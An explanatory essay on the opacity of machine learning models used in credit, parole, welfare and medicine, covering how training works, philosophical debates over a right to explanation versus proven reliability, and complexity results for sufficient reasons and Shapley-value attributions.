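# Why complex machine learning models are hard to understand and accept in high-stakes decisions

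## How statistical models learn, and what it means to understand one

A statistical model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a risk score, a category or a passage of text. Its internal numbers come from past data. Banks use such models to decide on credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to identify patients in danger, and public agencies to sort claims for benefits. These decisions are high-stakes because they can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income or rights.

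Some models are small enough to write on an index card. Others, especially deep neural networks, contain so many interacting numbers that nobody can follow how they produce a given output, even when every number is visible. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Secrecy can also make a simple model opaque, and philosophers distinguish further kinds of opacity. Opacity is a problem for the people affected by the decisions. It also hinders an old ambition in AI research, to build systems that give reasons, answer objections and change when a person shows them to be wrong. To object to a system's reasoning, a person has to identify a specific part of it to dispute, and such parts are hard to find in a large network.

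### Features, parameters and training

A lender's scorecard might add 30 points for a steady job and 20 for owning a home, subtract 25 for a missed payment, and compare the total with a cut-off. Job, home and missed payment are features, the inputs the model uses. The points assigned to them are parameters, also called weights. A banker could choose the weights from experience, but in machine learning an algorithm sets them using a large collection of past cases with known outcomes.

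Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure for neural networks. Researchers fix the general form of the model and draw starting values for the weights at random. A loss function measures how far the predictions lie from the true answers, for instance by squaring the difference. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight the algorithm works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight the other way:

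new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that researchers choose. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x. One training case has x = 2 and a true answer of 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, the error is 4 and the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −2 × 2 × 4 = −16, so a larger w would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, which fits the case exactly.

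The same arithmetic is much harder to follow with many weights. The slope for one weight can depend on the current values of all the others, and each change to that weight alters the others' slopes at the next step. A computer can log every step, but nobody decides what a particular weight should stand for, and someone who read the log would not learn why the weights ended up where they did. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity. Researchers judge the finished model by how well it predicts test data, which they kept out of the training, and adopt it if it does well.

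The building blocks of a network are hardly more complicated than the scorecard. A unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function whose graph bends. A common choice replaces every negative value with zero. Units are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and a network with many layers is called deep. Without the bend, a hundred layers could do no more than one scorecard, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

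### A network small enough to work by hand

Let two features, x1 and x2, each take the value 0 or 1. A points score that gives one point for each has the output x1 + x2. Now put a single hidden unit, h, between input and output:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = x1 + x2 − 2h

| x1 | x2 | Points score | h | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
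| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the points score, x1 is worth one point regardless of x2. In the network, x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it from 1 to 0 when x2 is 1, so the size and direction of its effect can't be stated without knowing x2. The average effect across the two cases is zero, even though x1 changes the output in both.

No choice of points can reproduce this, even with a cut-off. Suppose a score starts at *c*, adds *a* for x1 and *b* for x2, and must reach the cut-off *t* when exactly one feature is present and stay below it otherwise. Then *c* + *a* and *c* + *b* must each be at least *t*, so their sum, 2*c* + *a* + *b*, must be at least 2*t*. But *c* and *c* + *a* + *b* must each be below *t*, so the same sum must also be less than 2*t*.

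The interaction also makes the network harder to correct. If an expert objects that x1 counts for too much, lowering it from one point to half a point in the points score halves its effect in every case. In the network, halving the direct weight on x1 makes it count for less for people whose x2 is 0, where its effect shrinks from +1 to +0.5, but for more for people whose x2 is 1, where its effect goes from −1 to −1.5.

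This network is still understandable. Its output is 1 when exactly one of the features is present, and that sentence can replace the arithmetic. The hidden unit also acts as a switch between two points scores: the output is x1 + x2 while h is zero and 2 − x1 − x2 once h is positive. Larger networks are harder to summarise, because a network with *k* such units has up to 2 to the power *k* switch settings, each with its own points score. Adding features also makes the task harder, since even twenty yes-or-no features allow 190 pairs that might interact, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 distinct cases. A short sentence may still describe the output in every case, but nothing in gradient descent favours models that can be described so briefly.

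### From two features to trillions of parameters

A large language model is a deep network trained on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The layers combine and transform these lists, and the final output is a probability for every token that could come next. During pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, so the text itself provides the right answers. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The company then trained a single model to match the specialists.

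The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports 2.8 trillion parameters for its Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 blocks, called experts, at a time, which avoids much of the computation. Its model card still lists 93 layers and 104 billion active parameters. Reading the active parameters aloud at one per second would take about 3,300 years. Training runs of this size occupy whole data centres. The French company Mistral trained a one-trillion-parameter model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

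The datasets used to train language models have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Its records list about one billion items of text for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018, 370 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports that an average person of college age has experienced some 350 million words, but cautions that comparing people with models may mislead, because people meet language in a rich setting and models get only text. At face value, the training text of DeepSeek-V4 is tens of thousands of times larger than a young adult's experience of language, so no one could read through it to find out where one of the model's habits came from.

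These models are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. Anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and inspect each number. But unlike the "missed payment" entry on the lender's scorecard, the numbers are not labelled with what they mean. A unit halfway up a language model takes in the outputs of many other units, which are also unlabelled. As with x1, what a value contributes depends on the values around it, and this is true at every level. For example, the word "hardly" in a medical note contributes nothing by itself but can reverse the meaning of what follows.

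### Understanding a model, interpreting an output, accepting a decision

People who call for "explainable" models may want different things. Understanding a model means following how it turns inputs into outputs in general, well enough to predict what it would do with a new case. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a strict version of this standard, simulatability, which requires that users can work through the model themselves for a given input. Interpreting an output is a narrower task, such as explaining why an applicant with particular features was refused. Accepting a decision means being willing to use it or be bound by it.

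Any of these can occur without the others. A rejected applicant may learn that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result, which explains that output but not the rest of the model. In the two-feature network, losing x1 would raise the output for a person with both features but lower it for a person with only x1, so an explanation that is correct for the first person is wrong for the second. Understanding a model also does not guarantee accepting it. Someone can understand every line of a scorecard and reject it because one line deducts points for living in a certain postcode.

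People also commonly accept things they do not understand. Patients take medicines whose mechanism neither they nor their doctors could describe, because trials have shown that the medicines work. Those who think proven reliability is enough would treat statistical models the same way, with some justification. But a trial establishes only a success rate over many cases. A prisoner denied parole wants to know whether this decision was one of the failures. A reason is more useful for that than a success rate, because the prisoner can check it against the facts of the case and dispute it.

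### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to make a model understandable is to restrict its form before training. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Molnar and colleagues count linear regression, decision trees and decision rules among such models, because each learned part can be interpreted on its own. A weight in a weighted sum is the effect of its feature on the prediction, and a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, predict 0.6" can serve as its own explanation. But a regression with hundreds of features and complicated interaction terms is not easy to interpret, and neither is a deep tree. Statisticians therefore use techniques that push many weights to zero or cut branches off a tree.

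Being able to read a model is also different from knowing how the world works. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that uses wet ground to predict tomorrow's weather. Wet ground is a useful feature because it carries information about today's weather, which influences tomorrow's, but watering the ground will not make it rain. Even when a model's weights are easy to read, people can mistake them for causal effects.

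The alternative is to keep a complex model as it is and explain its output afterward, which is called post-hoc explanation. Some methods vary the input and record how the output changes. Counterfactual explanations, for example, describe a change to the input that would have led to a different result, and feature attributions assign each feature a number for its share in the output. Other methods train a surrogate, a simple model that copies the complex one. LIME, a widely used technique, fits its surrogate only to data close to the single case being explained.

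The two-feature network shows what a surrogate can lose. The weighted sum that best fits all four cases gives both features a weight of zero and always outputs 0.5, although the two features completely determine the true output. If the features may also take values between 0 and 1, a surrogate for inputs near (0, 0) gives each feature a weight of +1, and a surrogate for inputs near (1, 1) gives each a weight of −1. Both are accurate for those inputs, but a person who received one without being told where it applies would misunderstand the model.

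Post-hoc explanations are harder to check than predictions. Researchers can compare a prediction with the known outcome, but as Molnar and colleagues point out, they have no true explanation to compare with. For a contested decision, the most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed. An explanation can be clear, plausible and welcome but still unfaithful. Researchers can also examine the parts of a complex network and try to assign meanings to them, so the line between the two approaches is not perfectly sharp.

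### A short history

Early models were readable. Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were using linear regression by the early nineteenth century, and the expert systems of the 1970s used rules written by hand. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show its user which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described "two cultures" in statistics: in one, statisticians start from an assumed model of how the data arose, and in the other, they treat that process as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. Breiman argued for putting far more emphasis on prediction, and the field moved that way over the following decade. A deep network won the ImageNet contest in image recognition in 2012, and research on explaining such models took off around 2015, by Molnar and colleagues' count. Language models, like MYCIN, can give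 reasons for a decision, now in fluent prose. But while MYCIN's list of rules recorded the steps the program had taken, a language model generates its reasons token by token, just as it generates an answer, and they may or may not correspond to the computation behind the decision.

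## Philosophical analysis: kinds of opacity and whether they matter

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. First, companies and governments keep some models secret on purpose. Second, many people lack the technical training to read even a model that is open to them. The third kind comes from machine learning itself. An algorithm that adjusts a vast number of weights together to lower a loss does not work in steps that resemble human reasoning, so even a trained reader with full access can fail to follow it. The first two kinds do not come from a program's complexity. Even MYCIN would have been opaque to a patient whose hospital kept the rules secret, or to one who saw the rules but could not read them.

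Disclosure is the obvious remedy for secrecy. It would make COMPAS, a score that U.S. courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, much easier to understand. Its maker keeps the details secret, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that its documentation suggests a model people could follow. Disclosure also has drawbacks. De Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that published data can expose private facts, people who know what a model looks for can evade it, and companies can lose an advantage over their competitors. He would give full access to oversight bodies but generally not to the public.

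The remedy for technical illiteracy is teaching, or someone who can interpret the system on a person's behalf. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes how, after Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing.

Disclosure and technical training don't help much with a model like Kimi K3, because its parameters are already public and even experts can't understand it. People have to simplify the model, choose an interpretable one instead, or judge the opaque one by its results. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether good results are enough to justify relying on an opaque model.

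### Which properties make a model opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations, in which, as he wrote in 2004, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes his later, stricter definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements of the process relevant to knowledge.

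The payroll of a national civil service is opaque by Humphreys's demanding standard, because no accountant could check every addition by hand. Employees do not mind, because each can work through their own payslip. Unknown steps become a problem when someone has a reason to check them. Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help identify what is missing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules that connect inputs with outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. If a lender refuses an applicant because a clerk wrongly recorded a missed payment, the applicant needs to see the data from that run, since the scorecard's rules will not reveal the error.

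Doboszewski and Elder also point to an analysis by Søgaard (2023) of five properties of deep networks: size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Søgaard starts with a readable model, adds one property and considers whether people could still read it. Continuity means that values lie on a smooth scale, and a scorecard that gives 17.3 points instead of 17 is no harder to follow. Nonlinearity means that the graph of a unit's output bends, which people can also follow, as they do with an income tax whose rate rises above a threshold. Instrumentality means that internal values have no defined meaning, as when a scorecard first combines debts and late payments into one unnamed number. A reader can still work out what that number represents because it has so few inputs. But if the scorecard grows to a million entries, nobody can keep track of everything that contributed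 to a total, so size alone is enough to cause prediction opacity. Incrementality means that training updates the weights a few cases at a time. The finished model is as readable as before, but it is harder to tell how the weights arose because they can depend on the order of the cases.

So rounding a network's weights or making it linear will not make it readable if it stays large. But testing properties one at a time understates their combined effect. In a million-entry scorecard, anyone can look up how much one fewer missed payment would change the score, but in a large nonlinear network the change depends on the rest of the case, as it did for x1 in the two-feature network. How much such a change would help may be the most important question for a person contesting a refusal.

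Some philosophers doubt that complexity is the real obstacle to understanding. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a deep network's complexity does not limit how much scientists can learn about the world from it. This argument helps a scientist who wants to understand a disease, but not a patient who wants to know why a hospital refused to treat them.

### Why training is hard to follow

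While prediction opacity concerns the finished model, learning opacity concerns how training produced it. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems. One is sensitivity to starting conditions. A standard example from population biology computes the size of each generation, *x*, from the one before:

next *x* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.51, the formula gives about 0.530 after ten generations. Starting from 0.52, it gives about 0.996.

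Something similar happens with a network's random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned a classification task when researchers drew these weights from one bell curve, but failed when they drew them from another that differed in a single setting. In a second experiment, a similar change altered the error on test data by up to 12%. These experiments compared methods of drawing weights rather than tiny changes to particular weights, so they show less than the population example does. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that whether such a change counts as small is a matter of judgement.

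Machine learning researchers can record every weight exactly, but they can rarely predict, even roughly, how a given method of drawing a model's initial weights will affect the trained model until they have run the training. Meteorologists, by contrast, struggle with sensitivity to initial conditions because they cannot measure the atmosphere exactly.

The second property is feedback. The weights depend on one another, which makes a log of training hard to learn from. Predators and prey affect one another similarly, since the number of prey limits each hunt and each hunt reduces the number of prey. For realistic networks, researchers struggle to find a usable formula for how the weights change, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. This exposes them to the usual problems of experimental science, such as designs that favour the result they hope for, vaguely defined concepts,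 and findings that cannot be reproduced.

The training data matter as well, including single examples and their order. In one study that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the resulting model made different predictions for 16 of 30 test images. In another, a network learned to sort shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then more varied ones. How well it handled new shapes depended on when the researchers made the switch.

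Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. But feedback does not make training opaque by itself. The one-weight model that learned to turn 2 into 6 also has feedback, since each step changes the slope for the next. Wherever the weight starts, its distance from 3 shrinks by 40% at every step, so from a starting value of 1, the weight after *n* steps is exactly 3 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ. The difficulty arises when feedback acts on many weights joined by nonlinear units.

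The claim also depends on how much detail an explanation has to include. Biologists have equations for predator and prey populations even though they cannot write a formula for every hunt. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for similarly coarse descriptions of training. They know of no study that has checked whether explanations of training carry over from one dataset to another. Their argument makes it doubtful that anyone will explain training one weight at a time, but a coarser explanation may still be possible.

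Even if learning opacity were irreducible, it would not make the finished model unreadable. One sentence can summarize the two-feature network, regardless of how its weights came about. Learning opacity matters most to developers, who need to predict what retraining will change. A person denied credit by the model needs to know why, and the history of its weights would seldom help.

### The argument that institutions owe people reasons

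In 2009 the city of Washington introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh uses their case to argue for a right to explanation, which has the following structure:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to stand up for themselves, with the relevant information, in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid.
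2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
3. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. Therefore people have a right to them.

Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them and challenging mistakes. Kyle Behm's case suggests that people need explanations to do this, although a sceptic might reply that they need only evidence that something went wrong. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and they are unlikely to see what is wrong with using a test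 result unless the employer says why it should matter for the job.

The premise about cost is harder to defend. Explanations simple enough to understand may be inaccurate, and writing accurate ones for each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring disclosure of only the general rules and the reasons for them, and providing free experts to help people use them. For example, Australia's welfare agency detected supposed overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the fortnights without work. Once people knew the method, they could correct mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own case.

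That example involves a single crude rule, but a large network may contain no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh proposes approximating complex models with simpler ones, but acknowledges that a misleading approximation can give people a false sense of understanding. For the hardest cases, the proposal depends on the stakes. The right forbids a procedure that imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements if people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. Vredenburgh accepts more abstract explanations for procedures that distribute benefits.

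Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) object that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation. To be useful, an explanation must be true and open to independent checks. But in some decisions, such as filling a newly created post, people discover the right criteria only as they go, so insisting on reasons that outsiders can check would make those decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz still think that institutions sometimes owe detailed explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) and deny that there is such a right in most cases.

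These objections have less force against public authorities, which can usually state their criteria in advance. Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also gives a political reason to demand explanations from them. He argues that the public must be able to know what those who govern do with their power, and to challenge how they use it. A government that cannot explain its system does not meet that condition, however accurate the system is.

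### The argument that proven reliability is enough

Medicine has produced the best-known case against requiring explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They identify Alex London as a leading figure among the opponents. London argues that medicine often does not know why its treatments work, and that rigorous tests are frequently more dependable than theories about mechanisms. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a more general position, computational reliabilism, on which people are justified in believing a system's results if it is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reads such views as claims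 about just procedures. In outline, the argument is:

1. A decision procedure is justified if it leads to the right outcome often enough.
2. Tests can establish how often a system is right, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Choosing a less accurate system causes avoidable harm, such as missed diagnoses.
4. Therefore institutions may use the more accurate system even if it is opaque.

Durán and Jongsma require more than a high test score. A system that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it tested well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman discusses, points out that developers can detect bias even in an opaque model by comparing its outcomes across groups.

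Reliabilists often compare opaque models to drugs such as metformin and lithium, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. Critics answer that drug trial results usually hold outside the trial, while a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. During its development, one system detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did, but it could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Critics add that doctors at least know their own reasons for prescribing lithium, and can decide against it if a patient differs too much from the people in the trials.

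Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can also compare a patient with a model's training data, and that an explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. Both points are true, but the doctor may not know which differences between the patient and the training data matter. Ratti describes how a network can classify scans as cancerous using non-medical information in the image, and comparing patients' ages would not reveal this. Testing the model in each hospital that adopts it would be a better safeguard and would not require inspecting the model's internal workings.

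The comparison with drugs is weaker for credit and parole. A drug trial follows patients who took the drug and patients who did not. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a parole board cannot observe what a prisoner would have done if released. Doboszewski and Elder conclude from their study of astronomy that scientists can trust opaque methods where other methods provide independent checks. Such checks are often missing for people a system turns down, and the evidence of its reliability may cover only the people it accepted.

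Even good evidence that a model is reliable does not show a prisoner whether a particular refusal was a mistake. Reliabilists can reply that an explanation may not show this either, because a wrong output can come with a plausible explanation. Even an explanation that the prisoner can check is of little use unless someone has the authority to change the decision.

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but denies that an accurate tool ensures good ones. Human officials usually make the final decision, and they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Without explanations, it is also harder to find out what went wrong and improve the process. He proposes that institutions should be able to explain the decision, not necessarily the system. For example, an opaque model could search a benefit claimant's file for overlooked documents, while an official decides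 the claim and gives reasons based on the documents alone. This arrangement satisfies much of what Vredenburgh asks for, but it means giving up systems that make the judgement themselves. The public might or might not prefer it to a more accurate automatic decision.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

Human decision-makers are opaque too, so Zerilli and colleagues object to the double standard of demanding more of machines than of people. A judge may sincerely give reasons that did not drive her decision, and nobody can have her decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. An auditor with access to a model can change one input and run it again, which makes the model easier to examine in this respect.

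Vredenburgh can accept the comparison because the right to explanation applies to any institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses algorithms. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, employers should already have clear rules and record their reasons. Equal treatment would then mean requiring better explanations from people rather than accepting weaker ones from machines. One reason to be stricter with machines is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, while a prejudiced official affects only the cases she handles.

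Much of this dispute depends on which of two things "reason" means. A reason can be a justification, which others can check against the facts and the rules regardless of what the judge was thinking. It can also be the cause of the decision. An institution could justify a model's output without knowing how the model reached it, and a person could use that justification to argue that the decision broke the rules. But the justification would not show whether the person's postcode had changed the result. Finding that out requires a faithful explanation or a test that changes the postcode and runs the model again.

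Organisations can also use the word "inscrutable" to avoid responsibility. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and decided that it was fit for use. They must have had grounds for that decision, and others can examine those grounds. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, but a proper review would reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Kroll considers it malpractice for a company to apply learning software to data without considering what the results should measure.

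Kroll would have organisations record who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and how they tested the result. Kroll also wants them to build systems that can reproduce past outputs, which is possible because computers are deterministic and even programs that use random numbers can be made repeatable. Aircraft are also complex, but their makers can give strong guarantees of safety. Kroll does not support an individual right to explanation, because explaining decisions one at a time can miss unfairness to whole groups and leaves the imbalance of power in place.

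This objection is strongest against opacity caused by secrecy or careless development. However complex the Washington model was, the school system could have told teachers why it believed the scores measured good teaching. But good records do not remove the opacity that comes from scale, because a developer can document every choice and still be unable to say why a network refused a particular loan applicant. The applicant could use the records to challenge the lender's decision to adopt the network, but would lack grounds for disputing the refusal itself.

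## Mathematical results on what can be explained

An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal needs a statement about the model that is true and short enough to use. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved theorems about when such statements exist, how long a computer takes to find them, and how much they reveal. The theorems cover whole classes of models, including models not yet built. But each theorem relies on a precise definition of "explanation", which may leave out what the applicant wants to know.

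### Sufficient reasons

Suppose the lender's scorecard gives 30 points for a steady job and 20 for owning a home, subtracts 25 for a missed payment, and requires at least 25 points for approval. An applicant with a job, no home and a missed payment scores 5, so the lender refuses the loan. With no home and a missed payment, the applicant could not score above 5 whatever their employment. These two facts form a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are. The missed payment alone is not sufficient, because an applicant who also had a job and a home would score exactly 25. To reverse the refusal, at least one of the two facts would have to change.

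The full list of feature values is always a sufficient reason, but it only restates the case, so researchers look for smaller ones. Sometimes none exists. In the two-feature network, which outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present, changing either feature flips the output, so a sufficient reason must include both. Likewise, if a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its 100 features are present, the only sufficient reason for any output is the list of all 100 values, even though one sentence describes the model completely.

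*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of models with yes-or-no features by how fast the computation needed to explain them grows with their size. One type is the perceptron, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the scorecard. A computer can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision. It ranks the features by how strongly their values support the decision, then fixes them in that order until the remaining features can no longer reverse it. In the example, the missed payment supports refusal by 25 points, the lack of a home by 20, and the job counts against it, so the search stops after two features.

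A decision tree reaches a decision through a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. The answers along the path always form a sufficient reason for the decision, but some may be unnecessary, and finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For example, a computer can quickly check whether five proposed features of a tree suffice. To find five such features among 100, however, it may have to try some 75 million sets, and for twenty features there are over 500 billion billion. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for every problem in the class. Barceló and colleagues make the standard assumption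 that no such method exists.

For a multilayer network, even checking a proposed reason is hard. The problem is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers a computer can verify quickly. A single case that keeps the fixed features but gets a different output refutes the reason. Confirming the reason may require checking every combination of the other features, and with five of 100 binary features fixed, there are 2⁹⁵ combinations. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, because it adds a search through sets of features in which every check is itself a coNP problem. Even a machine that solved coNP problems instantly would still have to carry out an NP search. These problems are hard because networks can represent any logical formula, so a fast method for explaining every network would also solve hard logic problems.

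| Question about a decision | Points score | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would flip it? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features stay fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | #P-complete | quick | #P-complete |

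The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but they do not give a single ranking. The last row concerns counting, and #P is the counting counterpart of NP. On counting, a points score is in the same class as a network, and a tree is easier than either. The difficulty for points scores comes from weights with many digits. If the points are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, a computer can count the cases quickly.

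### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness result describes how computation grows in the worst case for a type of model, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, computed sufficient reasons for networks that classify small images. Their basic procedure starts with every pixel fixed and releases one pixel at a time. After each release, a verification program checks whether any permitted change to the released pixels could alter the classification. If so, the pixel goes back into the explanation. To save time, they merged neurons that behaved alike into a smaller network, which outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. A reason that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. When a check was inconclusive, they enlarged the smaller network and tried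 again.

The method took about two minutes per image for handwritten digits and nearly three hours for traffic signs. Two faster methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, produced sufficient reasons in at most 25% of cases. The slower method guarantees sufficiency, but only for pixel changes within a limited range. When the researchers stopped the search for digits after 100 seconds, the explanations still contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels. A proof that those pixels determine the classification is valuable to an engineer, but few people could use such a list to dispute a decision. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

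For decision trees, the problem is no longer hard if people accept a reason that cannot be shortened instead of insisting on the smallest. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a large deposit, and also anyone who has both a job and a home. For an applicant with all three, the deposit is the smallest sufficient reason. A computer that tries removing facts one at a time, starting with the deposit, will end up with the job and the home, which suffice together but not separately. That is still a good explanation. This procedure is quick for trees, but for networks it involves many checks that are each hard in the worst case.

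Another option is to require only that the output stay the same with high probability. This often shortens explanations, but the one-at-a-time procedure relies on the fact that adding a true fact never makes an explanation worse, and that no longer holds. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have no debts or who have a guarantor, and one approved applicant has both debts and a guarantor. If two fair coin flips decide these features, the chance of approval is 75%. Fixing the fact that the applicant has debts lowers it to 50%. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, finding a probabilistic reason that cannot be shortened is NP-hard, even for decision trees. They prove that the task becomes quick, even for networks, if the explanation has to hold only on average over a fixed dataset. Such an explanation would help an auditor who wants to know which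 features drive a lender's decisions in general, but it does not tell a particular applicant which facts settled the case.

Ordinary sufficient reasons must hold even for impossible people, such as an eighteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. Excluding such cases could make the reasons shorter, but Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that it can also make them harder to find. The search must then account for a second model that separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, and this model may need to be a neural network even when the model being explained is a simple tree.

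People also may not understand a model that a computer can analyze quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check a sufficient reason for a decision tree with a million branches, but no person could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not present computational complexity as the definitive measure of interpretability.

### Dividing an output among features

SHAP, one of the most popular methods of feature attribution, uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For a model with *d* features, the attribution for feature *j* is:

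Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features without *j*, and |J| is the number of features in J. The value v(J) is the average output when the features in J have their values from the case and the others come from a baseline, such as the training data or a single reference person. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in J come before *j*. Φⱼ is therefore the average change in output when *j* switches from the baseline to its actual value, over all orders in which the features could be switched one at a time.

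In the two-feature network, take the case where both features are present and the output is 0, and let the baseline be a person with neither feature. Both fractions equal ½. Setting x1 to 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and setting it after x2 lowers the output from 1 to 0:

Φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0

By symmetry x2 also gets 0, yet removing either feature would flip the output. If the baseline instead consists of people whose features depend on independent tosses of a fair coin, the average output is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when only one feature is fixed and drops to 0 when both are:

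Φ₁ = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

Both features now get −0.25, although the model, the person and the formula are the same and only the comparison group has changed. Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly. The output is 0 for a person with both features and for a person with neither, so there is no difference to divide between the features, and it is fair to give each one zero. But a zero does not show that a feature doesn't matter.

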